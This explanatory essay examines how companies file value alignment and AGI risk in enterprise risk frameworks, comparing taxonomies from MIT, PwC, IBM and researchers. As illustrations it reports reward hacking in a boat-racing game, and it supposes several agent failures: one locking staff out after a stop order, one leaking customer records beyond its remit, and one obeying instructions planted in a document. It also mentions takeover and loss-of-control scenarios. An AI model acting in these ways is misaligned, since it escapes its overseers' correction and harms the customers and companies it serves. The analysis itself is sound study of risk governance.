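# Value alignment and AGI risk as ethical categories in corporate risk frameworks

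## What are value alignment, AGI risk and a corporate risk framework?

Companies list the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) under headings that include value alignment and AGI risk. Value alignment means agreement between an AI system's behaviour and chosen human values. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. AGI risk is the harm such a system might do. A corporate risk framework is the set of rules a company uses to decide which risks it faces, who deals with each one and how much to spend on it.

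Companies often classify value alignment and AGI risk under "ethics", "values" or "control". This brings together corporate risk management, which comes largely from finance, insurance and audit, and the study of alignment, which comes from computer science and philosophy. The two fields use "control" and "alignment" to mean different things. A risk framework is easiest to understand through an ordinary risk that doesn't involve AI.

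### A data leak, from start to finish

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is how a whole organisation identifies, scores, assigns and treats its risks. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides it into six steps: identify the context, identify the risks, analyse them, prioritise them, plan and carry out a response, then monitor and adjust.

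An imaginary retailer holds the names, addresses and payment details of two million customers. Its staff first write the risk as a scenario, because "data leak" is too vague to act on. Quinn and colleagues want a scenario to cover the source of the uncertainty, the conditions that make the event easier, the resources affected and the expected result. In their example, construction work severs an unprotected fibre-optic cable, the data centre loses its connection and the finance systems go down. In the retailer's scenario, a criminal might use a stolen staff password to copy the customer database, which has no second login check, and the company would have to notify customers, pay refunds and answer to a regulator. Staff enter this in the risk register, the company's list of risks, which records each one's category, score, owner and controls.

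The leak is a cybersecurity risk. If staff estimate that it has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cost $5 million, multiplying the two gives a score of $500,000 a year, which Quinn and colleagues call the exposure. The company ranks its risks by that number or by a coarser scale of high, moderate and low.

The company then names an owner, who is accountable for keeping the risk within its limits. For this leak, the owner might be the head of customer systems. *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Calagna, Cassidy and Park, 2021), a paper on applying ERM to AI, lists five responses an owner can choose from: accept, avoid, pursue, reduce and share. The retailer could avoid part of the risk by deleting the payment details, share some of it with an insurer, or reduce it by encrypting the database and adding the missing login check. Risk managers call such measures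 controls. A control is anything that makes a risk less likely or less harmful, whether or not it involves the power to steer or stop a machine.

If the login check cuts the chance to 2%, the company still has an exposure of $100,000 a year, called the residual risk. Somebody has to decide whether to accept it by comparing it with the company's risk appetite, the amount and type of risk that its most senior leaders will take in pursuit of their objectives. If the residual risk is within the appetite, its owner accepts it and records the decision. If it is outside the appetite and managers still want to accept it, they will generally need approval from the board or another oversight body, according to Calagna and colleagues.

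Staff merge the registers of all departments, convert the scores to a common scale and cut the result down to a risk profile, a ranked list of the most significant risks. The board reads this profile rather than the whole register, so directors may never see a risk that a department scores low. Meanwhile, the risk's owner watches for warning signs, such as a rise in failed logins, and the cycle starts again.

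### What a category does

Quinn and colleagues describe risk categories as a way to consolidate entries by theme, so that a company can compare risk registers from different departments. They also describe boards that set an appetite and allocate resources for each type of risk, and specialists in each discipline (cybersecurity, legal, privacy) who interpret and apply the limits. In a company that works this way, a risk's category largely determines who owns it, which scale they score it on and whose budget pays for the response. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), the leading framework for ERM, describes every risk as a potential "request for resources", and the category helps determine who receives that request.

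The retailer could have filed its leak under "legal and compliance" instead. The criminal and the database would be the same, but the risk's owner would probably be the company's top lawyer, who would tend to score it in fines and lawsuits and spend on contracts, customer notices and staff training. Those measures are useful, but the login check might well come later because it belongs to somebody else's budget. The category can also affect how carefully the risk is scored. Quinn and colleagues observe that companies often put a dollar figure on cybersecurity risk in an ad hoc way, sometimes with less rigour than they apply to other types of risk.

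ERM exists partly to prevent this. Its advocates want leaders to look at all the risks together, across departments. But the departments still do most of the scoring and treating, so a risk probably stays where it was first filed more often than the theory suggests.

Besides cybersecurity, Quinn and colleagues name financial, legal, legislative, operational, privacy, reputational, safety, strategic and supply chain risks. Their list includes neither "ethics" nor "values", although they treat such lists as open to additions. A company that adds an ethics category has to give it an owner, a scale and a budget, as with any other category.

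### COSO, ISO 31000 and the three lines

Most companies base their risk process on an existing framework. One comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private American body sponsored by five associations of accountants, finance executives and auditors. COSO published its first enterprise risk management (ERM) framework in 2004 and the current one in 2017. The current framework has twenty principles in five groups, which run from board oversight and culture, through strategy and the assessment of individual risks, to review and reporting. COSO defines ERM as the "culture, capabilities, and practices" with which an organisation manages risk while it sets and carries out strategy, rather than as a department or a list of risks. COSO also warns of "misaligned" strategies, which do not fit the company's mission and values. A risk officer who talks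 about alignment may mean this rather than AI alignment.

The other common reference is *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000. It is a short set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for organisations of any size or sector. Its process resembles the retailer's. An organisation sets the scope and criteria, identifies, analyses and evaluates the risks, treats them, and monitors, records and reports on them. ISO says organisations cannot be certified to the standard. ISO is preparing a third edition, and the comment period on a committee draft had closed by 1 March 2026.

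ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's, and the effect can be good or bad. Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, contrasts this with product safety, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people, property or the environment. From a company's perspective, AI risks are financial, reputational and legal. An AI product can be technically sound and profitable and still cause its users psychological harm, such as addiction, and Leone de Castris argues that companies should assess both kinds of risk. The choice of definition matters a good deal for AGI risk because most of the feared harm would fall on people outside the company.

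Companies commonly divide the work of managing risk using the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the business units that deliver products and services, along with their support staff. They run the activity that creates the risk and are responsible for managing it. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance, security and similar fields, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and answers to the board. At the retailer, the customer systems team keeps the database safe, the security and compliance offices question how well it does so, and the auditors test whether each has done what it reported. Older documents use the name "three lines of defense". The IIA (2020) dropped "of defense" because taking risks well also involves seizing opportunities.

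In its model, the IIA lists "acceptable ethical behavior", along with compliance with laws and regulations, among the aims that second-line staff may look after. It also says the first line remains responsible for managing risk even where such specialists exist. An ethics board that reviews AI products would therefore normally count as second line. It can object and advise, but somebody in the business still has to be responsible for the risk. Calagna and colleagues cite a 2020 Deloitte survey in which only about 26% of companies using AI had a single executive responsible for its risks. Practice has presumably changed since then.

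### Alignment, AGI, loss of control and existential risk

In AI research, a system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intend, and alignment is also the name of the field that tries to achieve this. *What is AI alignment?*, an IBM explainer (Jonker and Gomstyn, 2024), defines alignment more broadly as the process of encoding human values and goals into AI models. It gives the example of a chatbot asked for instructions to build a weapon, which may provide them or refuse depending on how its creators aligned it.

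An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than the intended ones. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Its developers wanted it to win races, but the game also awarded points for hitting targets. The system stayed in a lagoon and hit targets there repeatedly, collecting points without winning the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without achieving the intended goal.

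Value alignment also requires someone to choose which values count before anyone can check a system against them. Jonker and Gomstyn describe a hiring tool that learns from the records of a mostly male workforce and goes on to favour men. Even if the tool reproduces its data accurately, it violates the value of equal treatment. Jonker and Gomstyn also point out that people disagree about values across companies, cultures and even families. Getting a system to pursue the chosen goal reliably is a separate, technical task, and a developer could succeed at it completely with a goal that most people would find repugnant.

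AGI is a level of ability. A single system that could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software, each at least as well as the staff who do so now, would come close to meeting most definitions. The definitions differ, so two people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. As an entry in a risk register, "AGI" is even less complete than "data leak", because it names a kind of machine but not what happens, to whom, or through which weakness.

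Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It could happen with an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps with limited supervision. For example, staff might order an agent that manages their company's servers to stop, then find that it has already changed the access settings and they cannot get back in. Wide permissions and poor safeguards could be enough to cause this even if the agent is not an AGI.

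An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic harm to humanity's future. In the standard illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system whose overriding aim is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Jonker and Gomstyn stress that the scenario is hypothetical and that AGI would have to come first. The fault is much the same as in the boat race, in that the goal leaves out most of what people care about, but the consequences would be far worse.

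Jonker and Gomstyn list both cases as risks of misalignment, alongside bias and political misinformation. But they follow an academic survey of the field in treating "controllability" (whether people can intervene) and "ethicality" (whether the system respects moral standards) as separate principles of an aligned system.

### Misuse, misbehaviour and who can act

Misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm with AI, is different from all of these cases and calls for different controls. Suppose the retailer gives its staff an AI assistant with access to customer records. A dishonest employee asks it to gather the records of wealthy customers, which it does, and then sells them. Now suppose that an agent told to clear a backlog of complaints sends the same records to an outside contractor because that closes the complaints faster, though nobody wanted it to. The customers suffer the same leak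 in both cases, but the company would answer the first with access limits and staff discipline, and the second with better testing and tighter permissions for the agent.

Leone de Castris partly separates misuse from misalignment, listing misuse among the risks that come from how people apply a system and "lack of full control over the model" among the hazards of the model itself. Real incidents can involve both, as when an outsider plants instructions in a document that an agent later reads and obeys. Some faults are not misalignment. For example, a model whose training data no longer matches the world will make more mistakes without pursuing a wrong goal.

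What a company can do depends on whether it is a developer, which trains the model, or a deployer, which uses the model in its business. A developer chooses the training data and the behaviour to reward, and can retrain a model that behaves badly. A deployer usually can't do these things, but it chooses the task, the permissions and the people who check the output, and it can restrict the system or stop using it. For the retailer, alignment is largely a quality of something it buys, like the safety of a delivery van. It can ask the supplier for evidence and keep the agent away from payment details, but it can do almost nothing to lower the chance that a developer elsewhere loses control of a far more capable system. Some companies are both developers and deployers, and many deployers adjust a purchased model with their own data, which gives them a share of the developer's responsibility.

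A register entry headed "value alignment" could therefore refer to a biased hiring tool, an agent that ignores an order to stop, or the end of human life. A company might be able to reduce the first risk but do little about the last. Grouping them raises three questions. Do the headings mark distinct kinds of risk? Where do companies put these risks, and who is then responsible for them? Does the grouping hide differences in severity? Severity here means the size and reach of the potential harm, and whether anyone could undo it.

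## Do the risks of AI fall into distinct ethical categories?

A company that gives ethical AI risks their own heading assumes they share something other risks lack, such as a cause or a type of harm. Published classifications of AI risk give that assumption little support, and they differ from one another, often for good reasons.

### Three tests for a category

A good set of risk categories should be mutually exclusive, so that two people classifying the same risk put it in the same category. The set should also cover every risk, and somebody should be able to tell from each category what to do.

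A set of categories can easily pass some of these tests and fail the rest. If a company sorted its AI risks alphabetically by first letter, each risk would have exactly one heading, but nobody would learn from the heading how to handle it. The heading "risks to children" overlaps with privacy, fraud and product safety, yet the person who receives a risk under it knows roughly what to check. Companies have most reason to care about guidance, since a risk's category tends to determine its owner and budget.

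*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 documents on the risks of AI. It observes that many taxonomies aim for coverage and accept overlaps, while others stay short and leave risks out. It also warns of what psychologists call jingle-jangle fallacies, using one name for different things or different names for one thing. For example, "privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that citizens are free from government surveillance, and "value alignment" is at least as ambiguous.

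### One leak, several categories

Suppose again that the retailer's agent sends customer records to an outside contractor to close complaints faster. The harm is a loss of privacy. The cause is misalignment, because the agent was trying to close complaints when the company wanted satisfied customers. Nobody intended the leak, and it happened after deployment. Responsibility may lie with the developer that trained the agent, with the retailer that let it send files outside the company, or with both. All these descriptions are correct, and each suggests a different heading for the incident.

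Published taxonomies sort AI risks by different criteria. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) sorts them by timing and cause. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) sorts them by accountability, with separate types for harm from diffuse responsibility, from wilful indifference, and from criminals or states that turn AI into a weapon. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys overviews of catastrophic risk and calls their choice of categories "fairly subjective".

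*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance, divides the field into three layers. "Intrinsic security" concerns the model itself, including its resistance to attack and its tendency to generate false information. "Derivative security" concerns harms that arise when the model interacts with users and the outside world, such as privacy leaks, bias and misuse. "Ethical security" concerns rights, legal duties and accountability, and includes value alignment. But when Jiang and colleagues discuss defences against attackers, which belong to the intrinsic layer, they credit alignment training with providing a model's basic safety. Value alignment therefore appears both as an ethical matter and as a property of the model. Bias, which many people would call the standard example of an ethical risk, is placed under derivative security.

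The table shows where the retailer's leak would probably go in each scheme.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Likely place of the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, causes | Who or what causes the risk, with what intent, and when | AI system, unintentional, after deployment |
| Slattery and colleagues, domains | Kind of hazard or harm | Privacy, or AI pursuing its own goals |
| Jiang and colleagues | Whether the problem concerns the model, its effects or institutions | Derivative security |
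| Chin | Seven separate dimensions | Unintentional, single agent, first-order, and so on |

None of these schemes is wrong, but a company gets into difficulty when it combines headings from several of them in one list. If a register has separate headings for privacy and misalignment, the leak belongs under both, and staff need another rule to choose between them.

### What 74 documents list as risks

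The AI Risk Repository is the most systematic attempt to compare the different schemes. Slattery and colleagues, a team centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, began their search in April 2024 and gathered 17,288 records. They used software that ranks papers by likely relevance, stopped after screening 7,945, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025, they had added 31 more that experts recommended. The team recorded each risk as its source presented it, which gave 1,725 entries, so the same risk can appear many times. The totals show how often people list a risk, and the database doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is.

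Slattery and colleagues found that some of the documents they reviewed sorted AI risks by cause, while others sorted them by the resulting harm. They concluded that a single taxonomy couldn't cover both, so they built two.

Their causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each category also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The team could code 1,480 of the entries (86%). Most of the rest gave too little information or didn't describe a risk. AI systems caused 42% of the coded risks and humans caused 38%. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%, and 62% of risks occurred after deployment and 13% before. The most common combination, at 18%, was a human intentionally causing harm with a deployed system. The second most common, at 14%, was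 a deployed AI system causing harm unintentionally.

The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. No domain or subdomain is called "ethics" or "AGI", although several include risks that a company might file under those names.

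The domain taxonomy started from a 2022 scheme by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, who had titled a similar list "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models". When Slattery and colleagues sorted their entries into this scheme, the most common ones that didn't fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition or weak governance, so they added categories for these. A well-known list of ethical and social risks therefore had no obvious category for a system that pursues the wrong goal. This may be because Weidinger and colleagues were writing about the language models of the time, but a company that based its ethics heading on their list would have the same gap.

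In the Repository, this risk is a subdomain called "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It belongs to the domain of AI system safety, alongside dangerous capabilities, lack of robustness and lack of transparency. It accounts for 7% of all risks and appears in 49% of the documents, compared with 63% for unfair discrimination and 56% for compromised privacy. The documents that leave out misaligned AI include IBM's 2025 list, which covers 16 of the 24 subdomains.

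A company's "value alignment" heading would not match this subdomain, though, because failures to respect human values are spread over three domains. The biased hiring tool belongs under unfair discrimination. Slattery and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that schedules patients efficiently but ignores justice, and they put it under lack of capability because the system can't reason well enough about morality. When people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer direct their own lives, the failure belongs under human-computer interaction.

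Of the three tests, the Repository does best on coverage. Slattery and colleagues say that its domains overlap, so the coders chose the most relevant one for each risk. A single reviewer coded each entry, and nobody has yet formally checked whether outsiders would make the same choices. The team recommends that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. This should help staff notice risks they have missed, but they would still have to work out who should deal with them.

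### AGI and other catastrophic risks

Lists that deal only with AGI have similar problems. McLean, Read and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed the literature on AGI risk and included just 16 articles. The MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) gives their six categories:

- AGI that removes itself from the control of its owners or managers
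- AGI that receives or develops unsafe goals
- the development of unsafe AGI
- AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management of AGI
- existential risks

The six categories describe an event, a cause, a process, a trait, an organisational failing and a degree of harm. One scenario could fit all six. A badly managed company develops an unsafe AGI, whose poor values give it unsafe goals, and it escapes control and wipes out humanity. The list is a reasonable record of what the 16 articles discuss, but it would work poorly as headings for a risk register. It also treats ethics as a trait of the machine, whereas in a corporate framework the word usually refers to the company's own standards.

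The articles were weak evidence. Their most common method was philosophical discussion. According to the same summary, few were peer reviewed, there was little risk modelling, and the field lacked clear definitions and standard terms. Research on advanced AI has grown greatly since then, so the review is better evidence of how people first organised the subject than of what is known now.

Chin tries to avoid choosing between categories by describing each risk along seven dimensions. He does this for six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk.

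| Dimension | What it records |
|---|---|
| Intent | Whether somebody means to cause the harm |
| Competency | Whether the model succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both cause it |
| Polarity | Whether it involves one agent or the interaction of several |
| Linearity | Whether it follows a direct path or arises from feedback and cascades |
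| Reach | Whether it stays with those involved or spreads to third parties |
| Order | Whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect |

This scheme gives fairly good guidance, because Chin attaches measures to many of the values. If the harm is intentional, developers can check who their customers are and detect malicious use. If it is accidental, they can analyse the causes of past failures. If it comes from an AI acting on its own, they can make its actions more visible or build systems that don't act as agents. For some values, such as "single agent", he offers only the general measures.

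Chin describes CBRN risk as intentional, linear, first-order and caused by humans using a capable model. He also classes its reach as "internalized", meaning the harm stays mostly with those directly involved. This is hard to accept for a released pathogen, since most of the people it infected would have had nothing to do with the model. Classifying by dimension replaces one difficult decision with seven smaller ones, and people can disagree about each. A risk register also needs one owner for each risk, and a profile of seven values doesn't identify one.

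None of the seven dimensions is ethical. Loss of control appears twice, once as a sudden risk and once as a gradual one, so a single "AGI risk" entry would combine at least two risks that Chin thinks worth separating.

### Technical and moral questions

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel divides alignment into the technical question of how to get a system to follow given values reliably and the normative question of which values it should follow. He thinks people should answer the normative question by looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can support, rather than by trying to find the one true morality. On this view, only part of value alignment is ethics. An ethics board might be well placed to decide whether a hiring tool should aim for equal treatment, but somebody else would have to find out whether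 the tool treats applicants equally.

Gabriel also argues that the questions are connected, because the way engineers build a system can make some values easier to put into it than others. For example, training that rewards a system for a high score suits moral theories that tell people to maximise something. So a company can't simply settle its values and then hand them to the engineers.

The two research communities that study harm from AI roughly follow this division. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers tend to trace it to institutions that reproduce old inequalities, and they ask whose interests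 the objective served.

The communities also criticise each other's priorities. According to what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, attention to unlikely but enormous future catastrophes takes money and talent away from addressing harms that people, often from marginalised groups, suffer now. The opposing criticism, the scoping argument, is that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" often lack the detail an engineer needs to change a model. Both arguments are about where to spend effort, so either could be right even if the risks themselves are not different in kind.

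### Near-term and long-term risks

People often describe the same disagreement as one between near-term and long-term risks, and a company might sort its risk register that way. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), argue that the split is a mistake and that the two sets of concerns have important connections. Prunkl and Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), point out that the phrase "long-term" combines four separate properties of a risk: coming from future capabilities, having delayed effects, being uncertain, and being extreme. A risk can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a present-day recommendation system could have effects that take decades to appear, and an extreme risk could arrive soon.

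Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reach a similar view from the research literature in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They find that ideas such as corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) and resistance to attack are relevant over several time horizons. For example, an agent that manages a calendar is a nuisance if it won't accept correction, but the same flaw could be disastrous in one that manages a power grid. Timing is a poor way to tell an ethical risk from a safety risk, though it still matters to a company deciding what to pay for this year.

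Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, challenges the usual categories more directly. In the conventional picture of an AI catastrophe, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligent system causes a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She contrasts this with an "accumulative" path, in which smaller harms from AI, none of them existential on its own, build up until they pass a critical threshold. For example, false information might weaken people's trust in institutions, job losses might make politics more unstable, and cyberattacks might then do damage that a healthier society could have repaired.

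Kasirzadeh notes that people usually call those smaller harms "ethical or social risks". If she is right, the ethics heading already contains some possible causes of existential catastrophe, and a company can't treat "ethical" and "existential" as separate categories. The accumulative path is a hypothesis, and its thresholds would be hard to identify in advance. But her conceptual point needs less evidence than her forecast, because it requires only that such a path is possible.

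### Two research communities

If ethical risks and safety risks were separate subjects, we might expect different people to study them. Roytburg and Miller tested how separate the two groups of researchers are. They collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 from 12 conferences on machine learning, language technology, and AI safety or ethics. They filtered these with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

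Of the papers studied, 44.6% matched only safety keywords ("pure safety"), 45.9% matched only ethics keywords ("pure ethics") and 9.5% matched both ("mixed"). The researchers then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Within five co-authorship links, a safety author could reach only 16.9% of ethics authors, compared with 21.5% in a network with randomly assigned labels.

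The gap looks real, but 83.1% probably overstates it. In the same network, 51% of authors are mixed, meaning they have used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%), and the three percentages fit together exactly if every link counted joins two authors labelled either safety or ethics. So the calculation seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to a side.

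Roytburg and Miller's claim that a few people hold the communities together also needs care. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Well-connected authors lie on a large share of the paths however the network's members are labelled, so most of the 58.0% is not specific to safety and ethics.

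The study measures who writes with whom. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Two groups can study overlapping risks and rarely meet, perhaps because they have different conferences, funders and university departments. The study also sorts papers by their vocabulary, so it could place two papers on the same danger in different communities because one uses the word "oversight" and the other uses "accountability".

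Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, to see what AI safety researchers study. They found the papers by searching two databases in November 2023 and following references from 11 influential papers, then sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as blurred images that cause a classifier to fail. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which included the papers on existential risk. Privacy violations, which a company might well call an ethical matter, appeared under both poor monitoring and poor specification.

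This result depends partly on how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. Their search terms included "safe", "align", and "robust" and its variants, which brought in a lot of ordinary engineering. They also left out online forums and most unpublished papers, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. Even so, the review shows that "safety" covers far more than catastrophe. They object to equating the two because it shuts out researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the catastrophic forecasts resist safety measures in general. The label "ethics" can also mislead if it suggests that nothing under it could be catastrophic.

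### A cause, a level of capability and a standard

The three terms on a typical corporate list of AI risks refer to different kinds of things. A lack of value alignment is a cause of harm. AGI is a level of capability that could make many kinds of harm larger or more likely. "Ethical" refers to a standard by which people judge a result, whatever produced it. In a register with these three headings, some risks therefore belong under all three and others under none.

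Misalignment, AGI and unethical conduct can each occur without the others. The system that circled a lagoon in a boat-racing game was misaligned, but it was far from AGI and did nothing unethical. An AGI that faithfully carried out a dictator's orders would be aligned with its user but morally terrible. A lender that knowingly used a simple, accurate model to find customers it could overcharge would be acting unethically without misalignment or AGI.

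A philosopher could object that misalignment differs from a plain cause such as a broken cable, because calling a system misaligned requires first deciding what it ought to do. On this view, identifying any alignment failure involves a moral judgement, so "ethics" is the right heading after all. The objection has some support in the Repository, where Slattery and colleagues include conflict with "ethical standards" in their definition of the subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals. Gabriel's claim that the technical and normative questions are connected also supports it.

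The objection is partly right. Where people disagree about the values, as they do about what counts as fair hiring, nobody can identify the failure without settling the moral question. "Value alignment" therefore refers to both a cause and a standard, and "misalignment" is a better name for the cause alone. But failing to meet a standard isn't always an ethical problem, even when people chose the standard on moral grounds. Although societies decide how safe a bridge must be partly by asking how many deaths they will tolerate, a crack from metal fatigue is an engineering problem. An agent that ignores an order to stop is much more like the cracked bridge than the disputed hiring rule, since almost everyone agrees that it should have stopped.

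A risk manager might object, more practically, that ordinary risk registers mix different kinds of heading all the time. The company risk categories that Quinn and colleagues list include cybersecurity, which is mostly a source of harm, and financial and reputational risks, which are mostly consequences. Companies manage with such lists, so headings can be useful without all being of the same kind. But they do have to lead to someone who knows what to do, as "cybersecurity" usually does. "Ethics" can do this for the question of which values a system should follow. As a heading for misaligned or highly capable systems, it indicates how people would judge the harm but gives little idea of what would cause it or how to prevent it.

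## Where do corporate frameworks put value alignment and advanced AI?

Companies rarely publish their risk registers, so the best available evidence is the advice they get from consultants, software firms and business associations. This advice shows what clients hear about value alignment and advanced AI. It is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is because it contains almost no measurements of harm. Firms that sell risk services also have a reason to list many risks.

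### PwC's "ethical" category

PwC, a global network of accounting and consulting firms, has used six categories for the risks of AI: performance, security, control, economic, societal and ethical. On one undated web page, the ethical category has a single entry, "values misalignment risk", which PwC describes as a conflict between the specific objectives a company gives an AI system and the wider values of the company and society. The control category has two entries, AI going "rogue" and the inability to control "malevolent AI". The page lists bias as a performance risk, along with errors and instability, and the spread of autonomous weapons as a societal risk.

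PwC's framework lists a system with the wrong objective under ethics and a system that people can't control under control. The two categories overlap, because a system can go rogue by pursuing an objective its owners never wanted. A retailer could file an agent that ignores the company's pricing policy under ethics, then move the same fault to control once the agent also resists attempts to stop it. PwC defines neither "rogue" nor "malevolent", so clients have to guess where the boundary is.

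PwC's *With AI's great power comes great responsibility* (2019), a report from the network's Indian firm, uses the same six headings and gives some idea of what "control" meant at the time. In its two examples, fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice and stole more than €200,000, and researchers identified individuals in an anonymised health dataset. In both cases people used AI as they intended and didn't lose control of it. The report also covers a survey of nearly 1,000 executives and other decision makers. Worldwide, 65% weren't confident that they could detect and shut down a malfunctioning AI system, compared with 81% in India. The survey is old and relies on self-assessment, but it concerns control in the literal sense.

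PwC's *Responsible AI* (2021), a page from the Malaysian firm, replaces an earlier "Ethical" category with "Enterprise". Values misalignment is now one of five entries there, along with reputation, financial performance, legal and compliance risks, and discrimination. PwC explains that people still disagree about what AI ethics means in practice, and concludes that the other categories are "inherently ethical risks as well". This is close to treating ethics as a standard for judging every risk. But putting values misalignment under "Enterprise" also presents it mainly as a threat to the company. The categories overlap too, since discrimination appears under both performance and enterprise.

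The control category also changed. It no longer includes "malevolent AI", and its entries are now lack of human agency, lack of clear accountability, and "detecting rogue AI and unintended consequences". The last entry combines systems that escape control with any unplanned side effect.

The "Ethical" version almost certainly came first. It was in use by October 2019, whereas the earliest dated page with "Enterprise" is from 2 July 2021. An undated PwC Indonesia page has much of the newer wording, and the only dated award on it is from 2020, which fits a change in 2020 or 2021. The change didn't reach every country at once. PwC's national firms are separate legal entities, and the "Ethical" version has also appeared on PwC's Swiss site, so clients in different countries could have received different classifications.

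By August 2025, PwC's Indian firm had a third scheme, set out in *Driving trust and security in AI*, which sorts risks by where they do damage. It lists six risks at the level of the AI system: bias and discrimination; security; performance; lack of accountability; opaqueness and misinformation; and control. It lists financial, reputational and legal risks at the company level, and societal risk, economic risk and "AI takeover risk" at the national or global level. The scheme has no ethical category and no entry for values misalignment, although PwC still asks clients whether their algorithms make decisions that align with their values.

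Sorting risks by level improves on the older schemes by separating the takeover of a country or the world from ordinary control faults. But it also makes takeover look like a problem for someone other than the client. PwC doesn't define takeover risk, and the services it offers, such as security frameworks and simulated attacks, deal with the client's own systems. PwC India also uses a different scheme in *Bridging policy and practice*, which divides the risks of generative AI into data, model and bias, prompt or input, and user risks, and has no category for alignment or takeover.

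### Value alignment as acceptable output

IBM, which sells software for AI governance, uses "value alignment" as a heading in its own right. IBM's *AI risk atlas* is an online catalogue for companies that build or use AI models. The edition of 7 February 2025 has four categories: training data, inference (the stage at which a model processes a request), output, and non-technical risks. Value alignment is a group within output. It has five entries, which Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, define as follows:

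- Incomplete advice: the model gives advice without enough information, and somebody may come to harm by following it.
- Harmful code generation: the model writes code that causes harm or unintentionally affects other systems.
- Over- or under-reliance: a person trusts the model when it is probably wrong, or doesn't trust it when they should.
- Toxic output: the model produces hateful, abusive, profane or obscene content.
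- Harmful output: the model generates language that leads to physical harm.

This is the narrow corporate sense of value alignment. Four of the entries concern the content of a model's answers. Over-reliance concerns the user's judgement, so even a model that behaves well could cause it. None of the entries covers the goal the system is pursuing. Data bias belongs to a separate fairness group, and deliberate abuse falls under misuse. Hate speech therefore counts as misuse when a user sets out to generate it, but as a value alignment risk when a model produces it unprompted. This separates misuse from misbehaviour more clearly than PwC did in 2019.

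The narrow sense is also easy to test. A company can read a thousand of a chatbot's replies and count the toxic ones. Bagehorn and colleagues link the entries in the Atlas to detectors, which are programs that run alongside a model and flag certain kinds of content, and to actions recommended in US government guidance. They suggest that a company go through the list for each planned use of AI, plan how to reduce each relevant risk with tools, human oversight or both, and record why the other risks aren't relevant.

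The number of categories depends on the edition. The paper, dated 11 March 2025, has four, with "input" in place of "training data", but its catalogue is longer than the online list from the month before. The catalogue includes poor preparation of training data, which can produce a model that departs from its "intended values", and retraining on bad output, which can make a model's faults worse. These two are closer to causes of misalignment. By May 2025, IBM had added another category for agents. The original core of the value alignment heading remained, and in an October 2025 version of the data, IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* still shows toxic output in that group.

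The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) uses the term much more broadly. It defines a system as value-aligned if its behaviour, decisions and outcomes agree with human values, ethical principles, social norms and human rights. The Forum brings companies together with academics and governments, and the council that produced the paper included staff from Google and IBM.

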